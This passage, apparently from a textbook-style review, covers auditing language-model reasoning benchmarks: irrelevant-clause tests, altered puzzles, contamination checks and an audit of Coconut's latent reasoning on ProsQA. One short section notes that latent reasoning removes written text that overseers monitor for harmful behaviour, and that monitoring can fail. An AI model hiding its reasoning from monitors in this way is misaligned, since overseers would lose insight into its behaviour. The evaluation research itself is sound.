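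In the other intervention in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but should not affect the answer. Scores fell much more, and Ivanova and colleagues found that the falls were significant for every model. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

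GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. But the prediction of "no change" holds only if the clause is irrelevant. A reader might reasonably wonder why anyone would mention five small kiwis if they count like the others.

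A re-run in March 2026 tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used 1,000 of the published GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template. The questions with added clauses had never been released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each question, following the paper's three examples. Dropping the malformed clauses left 945. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 clauses, or 12.4%, as truly irrelevant.

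On the unaudited questions, scores fell by almost the same amount as in the original paper. On the 117 audited questions, they fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not significant for any of the three models. GPT-4o's smaller fall on the audited questions was due to the choice of clauses and not to improvement since 2024, because the version tested was the one available when the original paper came out.

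The re-run also has weaknesses, including its small sample of 117 questions. If the clause changed the result on 4% of them, the interval would extend about 3.6 points either way. That is narrow enough to rule out a 32-point fall on clauses like these, but not a 4-point fall.

The two auditors also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32. Claude Opus passed 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the low kappa may mostly reflect this difference in strictness. If the kappa refers to the decision to keep or reject a clause, the highest value possible with these pass rates is about 0.40, and a value of 0.32 means that Claude Opus also passed about 87% of the clauses that GPT-5.5 passed. The falls were not significant on the larger set that Claude Opus passed either.

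A more serious concern is that the filter may have kept the easy clauses, because the auditors were language models. If models tend to mistake a certain kind of irrelevant clause for a relevant one, the auditor will probably make the same mistake and reject it, which removes the clauses that would have misled the models being tested. One rejected clause was "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which a careful reader could ignore in a question about this season's bags. But the filter did not remove every misleading clause. It kept a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a question about fewer than 50.

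An experiment in the original paper is also evidence that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved examples from other questions, each containing an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. These examples should show a model that it is meant to ignore such clauses. Phi-3-medium still scored only 22.6%, compared with 29.4% with ordinary examples, and Llama3-8b stayed at about 19%. Both are small models from 2024, so the result may not apply to GPT-4o or newer models.

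The original questions would show how many clauses were ambiguous, but nobody outside the team can audit them. Only the unaudited clauses reproduced the fall, so the 32-point drop is poor evidence that GPT-4o could not reason about school arithmetic. The re-run doesn't show that current models ignore every irrelevant clause. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse on Bangla school problems as the number of irrelevant details rose from one to four, though those details would need the same audit.

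Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by designing the clauses to be irrelevant. *DAGGER* (2026) adds quantities that belong to other people, places or situations, such as another person's kiwis in a question about Oliver's. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), the instructions for writing distracting text forbid any information that would change the correct answer or support a different one. People who have not seen the models' answers should still check a sample.

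A second version of each clause would also help. "Five of them were rotten, so he threw them away" looks much like the original clause but changes the answer to 185. A model that had learned to ignore all such remarks would pass the first version and fail the second.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* includes an intervention of the third kind, which changes the answer but keeps the surface. The researchers edited 97 well-known puzzles as little as possible to make each answer obvious, and they call the results *unpuzzles*.

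One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by either zero or three. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

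Models that reason should do at least as well on the unpuzzles as on the original puzzles, while models that recall the famous solutions should do worse. The researchers also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. In one, for example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. This control tests whether a model can solve the easy problem when it doesn't resemble a famous one. Scores are in percent.

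| Model | Puzzle (97) | Unpuzzle (97) | Puzzle (64) | Unpuzzle (64) | Reworded unpuzzle (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The scores on the 97 puzzles and on the 64 chosen from them are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91 of the 97, so it must have solved at least 58 of the 64, or 91%, yet its score on the 64 is 72%. Either its answers or the marking must have differed. People marked the answers to the 97, while the researchers chose the 64 partly because a program could mark them.

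Within the 64, all nine models did better on the reworded unpuzzles than on the ones that resembled famous puzzles, which supports the view that the resemblance misled them. The gains varied widely, from 19 percentage points (about 12 questions) for GPT-4o to three questions for OpenAI's o3. Even if o3 got every question right after rewording that it had got right before, McNemar's exact test would give a 25% probability of a result like that by chance. On these 64, o3 also did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the puzzles. Resemblance cannot be the only source of error, since Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about a third of the reworded unpuzzles.

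The researchers also read the solutions for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 22 of those gave almost exactly the old solution and got the answer wrong. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but its only argument was that the old proof of impossibility no longer worked. It never described a series of meetings that would produce the required result.

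This is good evidence that recall interferes with reasoning in these models, though the researchers go further and conclude that language models mimic their training data instead of truly reasoning. A model that recognises a famous puzzle may also take the changed number for a typo. Telling it that the puzzle was altered on purpose would test that explanation.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. *GSM-SEM* (2026) applies a similar idea to GSM8K by rewriting questions so that their meaning changes, and tests GPT-5 among other models. In its printed examples, there are more failures over five runs on these rewrites than on rewrites that keep the meaning, but a failure rate can't be estimated from a few chosen examples.

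### How many sisters Alice's brother has

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used an even simpler question: if Alice has some brothers and some sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers, none above seven, and asked each version at least 30 times with each prompt.

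A model using the intended method should be equally accurate on every version. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, so its average of about 48% did not describe any of its behaviour well. GPT-4o averaged 59%, and many other models of the time scored close to zero.

The researchers used three control questions to rule out simpler causes. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original. Models that failed the original did well on all three, so reading the numbers, adding them and recognising Alice as a girl were not the problem. None of the controls requires looking at the family from the brother's side.

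A single method applied the same way each time can't easily explain the large swings. Forgetting to count Alice, for example, would give a wrong answer on all four versions. The intervention therefore rules out several accounts of how GPT-4 answered, without identifying the right one. Repeated runs measure the score on each version precisely, but four versions of one template are a very small sample of problems, and Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety as a key limitation.

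Reasoning models did better, though the scores of many still varied. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek R1 averaged 59%, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. Across this version and two harder ones, o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70%, and their scores varied only a little.

A good score on the original question may also be due to contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the question became public, answered nearly all versions of it correctly. It did much worse on a similar question, not yet public, that names both Alice and her brother Bob. To see whether training on the original question could produce this pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from its template. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original question but stayed low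 on the Alice and Bob question.

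## Testing on problems drawn another way

A model that does well on a generated test may have learned particular problems, patterns specific to one generator, or the skill being tested. The Llama model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on a single question template had learned patterns specific to its generator.

An evaluator can tell these cases apart by changing where the test problems come from. The table shows the expected results for three idealised models.

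| Test problems | Remembers instances | Has learned the generator | Has the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances from the same generator | chance level | high | high |
| A second sampler over the same problems | chance level | lower | high |
| Greater depth or size | chance level | usually lower | high, apart from slips |
| An independently built test of the same skill | chance level | lower | high |

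New problems from the same sampler detect only memorised answers. A second sampler, like the one for SimpleLogic, changes which problems are common but keeps their wording and size. Larger problems, such as the 7-to-12-step graphs in the ProsQA audit, reveal when a model's method works only up to the sizes in its training data. An independently built test, such as CounterBench for CLadder, can also reveal patterns that two samplers share because they use the same templates.

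### Memorised problems

One way to check whether a model has memorised a problem is to show it only the beginning and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave language models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. On a newer set, LiveMathBench, it reproduced none of the endings and got 2% of the answers right. Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems, so the endings were not easy to guess.

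This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500. It doesn't show how much memorization raises the model's score on complete problems, because the model may be able to solve some of them without relying on memory. To measure that effect, an evaluator needs new problems of the same difficulty.

GSM1k was an early attempt to test models on newly written problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and aimed for a set number of solution steps. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k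 problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost little or nothing. Even models with a clear drop could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

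GSM1k's makers deliberately copied the patterns of GSM8K, so testing on GSM1k can't rule out that a model has learned to rely on those patterns. A closer replica is better at isolating memorised problems but less able to detect anything else.

### Why fresh instances are not enough

A new random seed changes the problems a generator draws but not its code. Memorised answers are useless on the new problems, but a shortcut such as counting words works as well as before.

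*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured this difference with ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule for changing a coloured grid from a few examples. Its generators produce new grids for the same rule. Every wrong attempt and every extra example uses part of a budget, and a failure uses all of it. One system wrote and stored a Python program for each rule it met. On new grids for 25 familiar rules, the stored programs reduced budget use by 65% with one language model and 81% with another. On 100 unfamiliar rules, the reductions were 3% and 5%, which are indistinguishable from zero.

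The stored programs are legitimate solutions, so the first result is good evidence that the system can apply those 25 rules, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the system can work out new ones. Training can improve both abilities. When Lenton and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one, it saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones.

The same limit applies to RandomCalculation, a generator that Wu and colleagues built to avoid contamination. It produces arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The researchers used these to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards good answers. The model improved steadily when the rewards were correct. But the researchers trained it on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others with the same number of steps from the same generator, so it may have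 become better at arithmetic in general or only at this kind of expression.

Holding back part of a published test doesn't help either. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split 250 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, in half. They trained the language model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%, about the same as on the half it had trained on.

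On TrueDetective, a related test, it stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning that practice on some items helps with the rest of the benchmark but not with related benchmarks. They acknowledge that the TrueDetective result is weak evidence, because guessing scores about 24% and the test may be too hard for an improvement to show. In a similar experiment on programming problems, practice on the MBPP benchmark also raised the score on another benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. They advise evaluators to report results on a control benchmark where the model scores well above chance.

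Much smaller amounts of rewritten questions also affected scores. With four rewritten versions of each question among 10,000 training examples, a rate the researchers estimated from Olmo's real training data for MBPP, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without them. For Olmo, the difference was partly because the model trained on clean data got worse. None of the usual developer filters tested removed more than 6.5% of the rewritten duplicates the researchers had found in the training data.

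A secret test has the same weakness if its makers draw it the same way as the public problems. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that this weakness has affected the first two versions of ARC, whose tasks people write by hand. Their prompt to Gemini 3 presented grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning. This suggests that it had trained on a lot of ARC data, but they could not tell how much that raised its score. For the next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a private set deliberately drawn from a different distribution than the public one. The private set is also harder for people, so a lower score on it would not by itself show that a model had learned patterns specific to the public set.

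Training on generated problems can also build a broader skill. Sileo and colleagues found that training on each collection of generated problems they compared improved performance on other reasoning tests in at least some settings. *REASONING GYM* cites an earlier project, Logic-RL, in which training on generated logic puzzles helped with competition mathematics. If there is evidence that a model trained on a generator's output, that is therefore a reason to test it on other problems rather than dismiss its score.

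### When training on the test makes no difference

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether a test on unseen problems still measures anything after reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on the test problems themselves, then gave both the test. Their *Oracle Performance Gap* is

(*T* − *R*) / *T*

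where *T* is the test score of the copy trained on the test and *R* is that of the copy trained on the training problems. A large gap means that seeing the test in advance was a big advantage. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | No extra training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
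| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 | −5.1 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 0.7 |

With a smaller Qwen2.5 model included, the gaps ranged from −5.1% to 1.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that success on unseen problems is no longer enough to show generalisation. But a model that had learned the skill would also show no gap. The copy trained on MATH's test problems still failed a quarter of them, so it had not simply memorised the answers during reinforcement learning. The small gap does show that unseen problems from the same benchmark can't distinguish a model that has learned the skill from one that has learned the benchmark's generator or, in this case, its style of question.

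For comparison, the researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers or solutions, and found gaps of 4.7% to 36.0%. This training damaged some of the models. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test itself, less than it scored with no extra training. The larger gaps are therefore a poor standard for what a valid benchmark should produce.

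Chen and colleagues then tried three harder tests. In the first, they sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. The table compares accuracy, in percent, on the hardest level.

| Model | Level 5 problems used | No extra training | Trained on level 1 | Trained on level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | from the training set | 52.0 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
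| 7B | new | 50.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 3B | from the training set | 43.5 | 41.0 | 46.5 |
| 3B | new | 22.5 | 32.5 | 47.5 |

They conclude that practice on hard problems carries over to easy ones better than the reverse, and that average scores hide this. The 7B model's 12-point advantage from hard training was measured on problems it had trained on. On new problems the advantage is 2.5 points, or one problem if each level had 40, as the scores suggest. The 3B model's 15-point advantage would be six problems. The researchers also used scores on these same test problems to choose which version of each model to keep. Reporting scores by difficulty is still sensible, but these results are weak evidence for the asymmetry.

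The distribution test used 2,000 closely related mathematics problems for training and five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from them. Training improved accuracy by 17.5 points on the nearest set and by less than a point on the next. It made no difference on the third and lowered accuracy by 1.25 and 2.5 points on the two farthest. Chen and colleagues describe these losses as active harm, but in sets of 80 they amount to one and two problems. The evidence that the gain disappears with distance is more convincing, though the model started at only 28.8% on the nearest set and 47.5% on the farthest, so it had more room to improve on the nearest. The distances also come from a two-dimensional map of the problems' wording, which is only a rough guide to whether they need the same method.

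For the counterfactual test, Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced a rule in each MATH problem with a false one and wrote a new solution. The trained 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3B model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the models recite knowledge instead of reasoning. They did not report the models' accuracy before the extra training, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the fall.

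The altered problems are also open to dispute. One defines speed as time divided by distance and gives the answer in kilometres per hour, although the new definition gives hours per kilometre. Another tells the model to add before multiplying, and its answer depends on reading 3*x* − 2 as 3(*x* − 2), but a careful reader might treat 3*x* as a single quantity. A useful control would give the false rule an invented name, such as "the dax of a journey is its time divided by its distance". If accuracy recovered, the model could follow new rules and had trouble only when a familiar word changed meaning.

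All the models in the study belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and some models in that family had memorised MATH-500. Leakage could therefore explain the results, although Chen and colleagues rule it out because training improved the scores. Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, which they attribute to the model retrieving memorised answers.

### A second sampler can change the difficulty too

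RuleTaker is a generated test in which models draw conclusions from facts and rules in simple English. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2021) took two models trained on RuleTaker and tested them on problems of the same form from a different sampler. The models scored 97.5% and 98.7% on RuleTaker's own problems but 57.7% and 59.6% on the new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

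The new sampler was based on *satisfiability*, the question of whether all the rules in a set can be true together. With few rules the answer is nearly always yes, and with many it is nearly always no. Richardson and Sabharwal chose the number of rules so that each answer was about equally likely, which makes that number less useful as a clue. Problems near this point are also the hardest. A standard solving program needed no trial assignments for the typical RuleTaker problem, so a model that had learned to follow simple chains of rules might still fail the new set. An evaluator should include easy problems from the new sampler to tell whether a model fails because it relied on clues or because the problems are harder.

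Using more than one new sampler also helps. Saparov and colleagues trained a small transformer on star-shaped graphs, in which several chains lead out from the starting point. The model did reasonably well on graphs from their carefully balanced generator but less well on simple random graphs. An evaluator who had tried only the balanced graphs might have concluded that the model could search any graph.

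### What to check when a model fails on longer problems

Larger problems are often harder. To separate size from difficulty, Richardson and Sabharwal generated easy and hard problems of each size. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a model trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables. Guessing scores 50%.

| Variables | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 85.0 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 59.1 |
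| Hard problems | 88.5 | 80.7 | 72.7 | 61.4 | 51.8 |

Accuracy on the easy problems hardly changes up to 30 variables, so length alone isn't what lowers the hard scores. Above 30 variables, the easy scores fall too. This may be partly because some of these problems were longer than the text the model had seen in its original training.

An evaluator without such a set can pad short problems with irrelevant rules to the length of the long ones. If accuracy falls on the padded problems, the model has trouble with long texts even when the chain is short. The limit on answer length needs a separate check. GSM1k raised its limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) because some models ran out of space before they finished reasoning. Evaluators should count the answers that end at the limit and rerun those problems with a higher one.

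An unfamiliar format can also lower scores. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions came in the official chat format, which these models had not been trained on. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without that format. To control for this, an auditor can put the original problems into the new format and the new problems into the original one. If accuracy depends on the format and not on the problems, the new problems did not cause the lower scores.

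Even a model that uses the intended method will make more slips on longer chains. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *s*, and guesses between two candidates after a slip. Its expected score on a chain of *k* steps is

*s*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *s*<sup>*k*</sup>)/2

A model that scores 97.5% on 5-step problems completes 95% of the chains, so *s* is about 0.99. The formula then predicts a score of about 91% on 20-step problems. A score near 91% would not be evidence against the intended method, but a score of 60% would need another explanation.

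The prediction assumes that slips are independent and no more likely in long problems. To check this, the evaluator can give the model 20-step problems with the first 15 steps already worked out. If the model again scores about 97.5%, the length of the problem has not made individual steps harder. Slips at a constant rate also make accuracy fall gradually as problems get longer, whereas the graph-search model that Saparov and colleagues trained on up to 12 steps could manage 14 but no more.

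### What to check when a model succeeds

A shortcut that works on the original problems may also work on the new ones. If a generator makes the correct candidate appear most often in 90% of its problems, whatever the length of the chain, a model that picks the most frequent candidate will score 90% on both 3-step and 20-step problems. The model would then seem to have learned a method that works for chains of any length.

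The evaluator should therefore measure the shortcut baseline again on every new set and examine its conflict subset. Better still, the evaluator can build the new sampler so that the suspected feature points to the wrong answer about half the time.

An independently built test gives some protection against shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because a different team with different code is less likely to reproduce them. The wording, the answer format and often the difficulty also change, so a model that has the skill may still fail, which makes success stronger evidence than failure. If the test is public, the model may have trained on it too, and the evaluator should check whether the model can reproduce the rest of a problem when shown only the start.

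## Worked audit: the ProsQA graph test and claims about hidden reasoning

ProsQA is a generated test with the same two-candidate form as the problem about Max. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to support the claim that latent reasoning lets a language model search several routes through a problem at once. The paper's model, Coconut, scored 97.0% on the test. Other researchers have since removed Coconut's internal steps, replaced them with meaningless fillers, edited the problems and rebuilt the test.

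### How ProsQA builds a problem

A ProsQA problem describes a network of one-way links in sentences such as "Every terpus is a gerpus." Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, print a short one with 16 links:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Eva | sterpus, zumpus |
| Tom | storpus, boompus |
| Max | rorpus |
| sterpus | zumpus, timpus |
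| zumpus | timpus, jompus |
| jompus | terpus, rorpus |
| timpus | lorpus, tumpus |
| tumpus | terpus |
| terpus | gerpus |
| storpus | boompus |

The question is whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. The shortest route takes four steps, from Eva to zumpus, jompus, terpus and gerpus. Only Tom leads to boompus. The average problem is larger, with 23 points and 36 links, and its shortest route takes 3.8 steps.

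An appendix by Hao and colleagues gives the generator's procedure:

1. Start with two unconnected points. One becomes the person in the question, and the other starts a rival family.
2. Add points one at a time, each with a random number of incoming links (about 1.5 on average).
3. Choose where those links come from. For 35% of new points, they can't come from the rival family. For another 35%, they can't come from the family of the person in the question. The remaining 30% have no restriction.
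4. Prefer sources that are already deep in the network, which makes routes longer.
5. Give people's names to the points without incoming links and nonsense nouns to the rest.
6. As the right candidate, pick an end point that the person in the question leads to and the rival does not. For the wrong candidate, do the reverse. Put the two in random order.

The restrictions in step 3 keep the two families apart and similar in size, which Hao and colleagues intended as a guard against shortcuts.

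### Internal steps in place of written ones

A language model normally turns its last internal state, a long list of numbers, into a word and reads that word as its next input. Coconut skips the word and feeds the internal state straight back in. To train it, Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and taught it to write out full solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one internal step, later the first two with two, and so on up to six, the most any ProsQA problem needs. Training scored the model only on the remaining text, so nothing specified what an internal step should contain.

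GPT-2 scored 77.5% when it wrote out its steps and 76.7% when trained to answer directly, so Coconut's 97.0% looked like a large gain from internal reasoning. To see what the internal steps contained, Hao and colleagues interrupted them and made the model write its next step. After the first internal step in one problem, four points were possible, and the model gave the likeliest a probability of only 0.33. After the second, it gave 0.87 to a point beyond one of the other three. Hao and colleagues compared this to *breadth-first search*, which explores all routes in parallel, one step at a time.

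The same paper already contained a reason for doubt. A model that went through the same training stages but had no internal steps scored 95.5%, and another with fixed filler tokens in place of the internal steps scored 96.6%.

The claim matters for safety because some oversight relies on reading what a model writes before it answers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that latent reasoning removes this text, which people can monitor for signs of harmful behaviour. The paper also warns that researchers who wrongly believe they have decoded a model's search may monitor a pattern that has little to do with its answers.

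### Taking the internal steps away

Ablation directly tests whether Coconut needs its internal steps. Aswal and colleagues trained several GPT-2 models, then made them answer with no extra steps. The arithmetic problems came from GSM8K, and scores are in percent.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
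| Filler tokens, same training stages | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI, another latent method | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On ProsQA's 500 test problems, the difference between 98.0% and 97.8% is one problem. Coconut does need its internal steps for arithmetic, so the ablation can detect dependence on them.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, got the same result by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers, a different scoring method. Coconut built on GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without its internal steps, and three newer small models lost at most one percentage point when these were removed.

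Cui and colleagues kept the internal steps but added random noise, more than a hundred times the size of the internal state, just before the answer. Coconut built on Llama 3.2, a model with about a billion parameters, still scored 99.4%. The GPT-2 version fell from 97.8% to 89.0%. That drop is weak evidence that the GPT-2 version needed its internal steps, because removing them hardly changed its accuracy, and noise that large can disrupt a model that would perform well with no input at that position.

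In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) traced Coconut's advantage over a model that answers directly to a difference in training. Coconut's training includes written solutions that are later removed, while the direct-answer model's training never includes them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer in three ways: directly, with written steps and with internal steps. When the direct and internal modes had the same training data, Coconut was exactly as accurate in both, and the 20-point advantage disappeared.

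Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from larger models on a different kind of task in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* They swapped internal steps between different MMLU questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This hardly changed Llama 3 8B's accuracy (60.9% to 61.0%), while swapping written steps lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. Swapping internal steps still changed 17.9% of the model's answers, so those steps had some influence. Many MMLU questions may also need little reasoning.

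The ablations show that Coconut doesn't need its internal steps to reach these ProsQA scores, but the steps may still affect its answers. When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified certain components of Coconut's internal states, its ProsQA answers changed more often than when they amplified random components.

### Scores far below guessing

Some ablations produce scores that guessing can't explain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its internal steps and 13.8% without them. Choosing randomly between the two candidates would score 50%. A guesser would score 13.8% only if it named one of the candidates on about 28% of the problems and gave some other output on the rest.

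That output may have been an early point on the route. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had trained these models to name the first point after one internal step, the second after two, and so on, so the models had never had to name the final point without any internal steps. The ablation shows that the trained procedure depends on the internal steps, but it doesn't measure how well a model could choose between the candidates without them.

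Other very low scores also point to broken output. GPT-2 without training on the task scored 2.4% in the tests by Aswal and colleagues. When Cui and colleagues added their noise to models that write out their reasoning, GPT-2 fell from 81.0% to 0.0% and Llama from 90.6% to 0.4%. They cite the contrast with Coconut's stable score as evidence that Coconut takes shortcuts, but this contrast overstates the difference, because a model that can no longer name either candidate has lost more than its ability to reason.

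A model can also score low by consistently picking the wrong candidate, as the language inference models did on HANS. An evaluator can separate the two cases by counting the answers that name neither candidate, or by comparing only the probabilities of the two candidates, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did for their pretrained models.

Another solution is to use questions with many possible answers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did this in 2026 to test whether language models can combine two or three recalled facts without writing any reasoning. A question in this style might be "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Isaac Newton died?" Newton died at 84, so the answer is polonium. A random choice among the elements would be right less than 1% of the time, so even a modest score would be hard to reach by luck. The evaluator still needs a shortcut baseline,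 because someone who guessed knowing that most famous people die between about 50 and 90 would do a little better.

The answer format can also change how much a model depends on its internal steps. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, trained Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K problems, one with two answer options and one where the model wrote its own number. By the end of training, replacing all the internal states with noise changed 10.1% of the two-option answers and 87.4% of the open ones. A model guessing between two options would change about half its answers, far more than 10.1%. Jin and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to the format, because they trained the two models separately and the wrong options may have added clues.

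### The same pattern without a feedback loop

The ablations don't by themselves explain the apparent breadth-first search, since a model could carry out a search it doesn't need. Aswal and colleagues tested this with a matched control, the filler-token model in the table above. It went through the same training stages as Coconut and had the same number of extra positions, but learned tokens filled those positions, and no internal state fed back into the next step.

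If the feedback loop created the search pattern, the pattern should be weaker in the control. Hao and colleagues had described two signs of this pattern: a rising probability on points that lead to the right answer, and a falling spread across the alternatives. Aswal and colleagues found both signs in the control as well as in Coconut.

A second control kept the feedback loop but, 30% of the time, drew training examples from other stages instead of following the fixed order. The pattern reversed, with probabilities on the useful points starting high and then falling. The pattern therefore depended on the training schedule, and the feedback loop was neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

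Rizvi-Martel and colleagues offer a simpler account of what the probabilities mean. On five-step problems, they converted Coconut's internal states into probabilities for each point in the network. The final answer dominated from the beginning. In a model that wrote out its steps, the next point on the route dominated early on, and the final answer dominated only at the last step. This suggests that Coconut had selected its answer before the internal steps began. A model that has selected its answer, and was trained to write the second half of solutions, can also produce points along the route when an experimenter interrupts it.

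The controls are good evidence against the claim that Coconut's feedback loop carries out the search. They leave open whether Coconut and the filler-token model both search the network earlier, while processing the question.

### Several steps in a single pass

GPT-2 has 12 layers, twice the number of steps in the longest ProsQA route. It could in principle search the graph layer by layer, like the small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained, and find the answer before its first internal step.

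Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this possibility. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say that Coconut learned a "shortcut solution", meaning that it finds the answer in one pass and then copies it through the internal steps. This shortcut bypasses the internal steps, but not necessarily the reasoning. They note that their results don't cover reasoning that a model has absorbed into its ordinary layers.

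A search completed in one pass would be at least as hard to monitor as one spread over six internal steps, because it would leave neither written text nor a sequence of separate states to inspect. An auditor therefore needs to know whether Coconut follows the links at all, and can't find out by removing the internal steps.

### Editing one link

Jin and colleagues tested this by changing one link in each problem so that the right answer changed. In the problem about Eva, such an edit would replace the link from terpus to gerpus with one from terpus to boompus, so that Eva leads to boompus instead of gerpus. A search program confirmed that each edit changed the answer. No single edit worked for 95 of the 500 test problems because there was more than one route, which left 405 problems.

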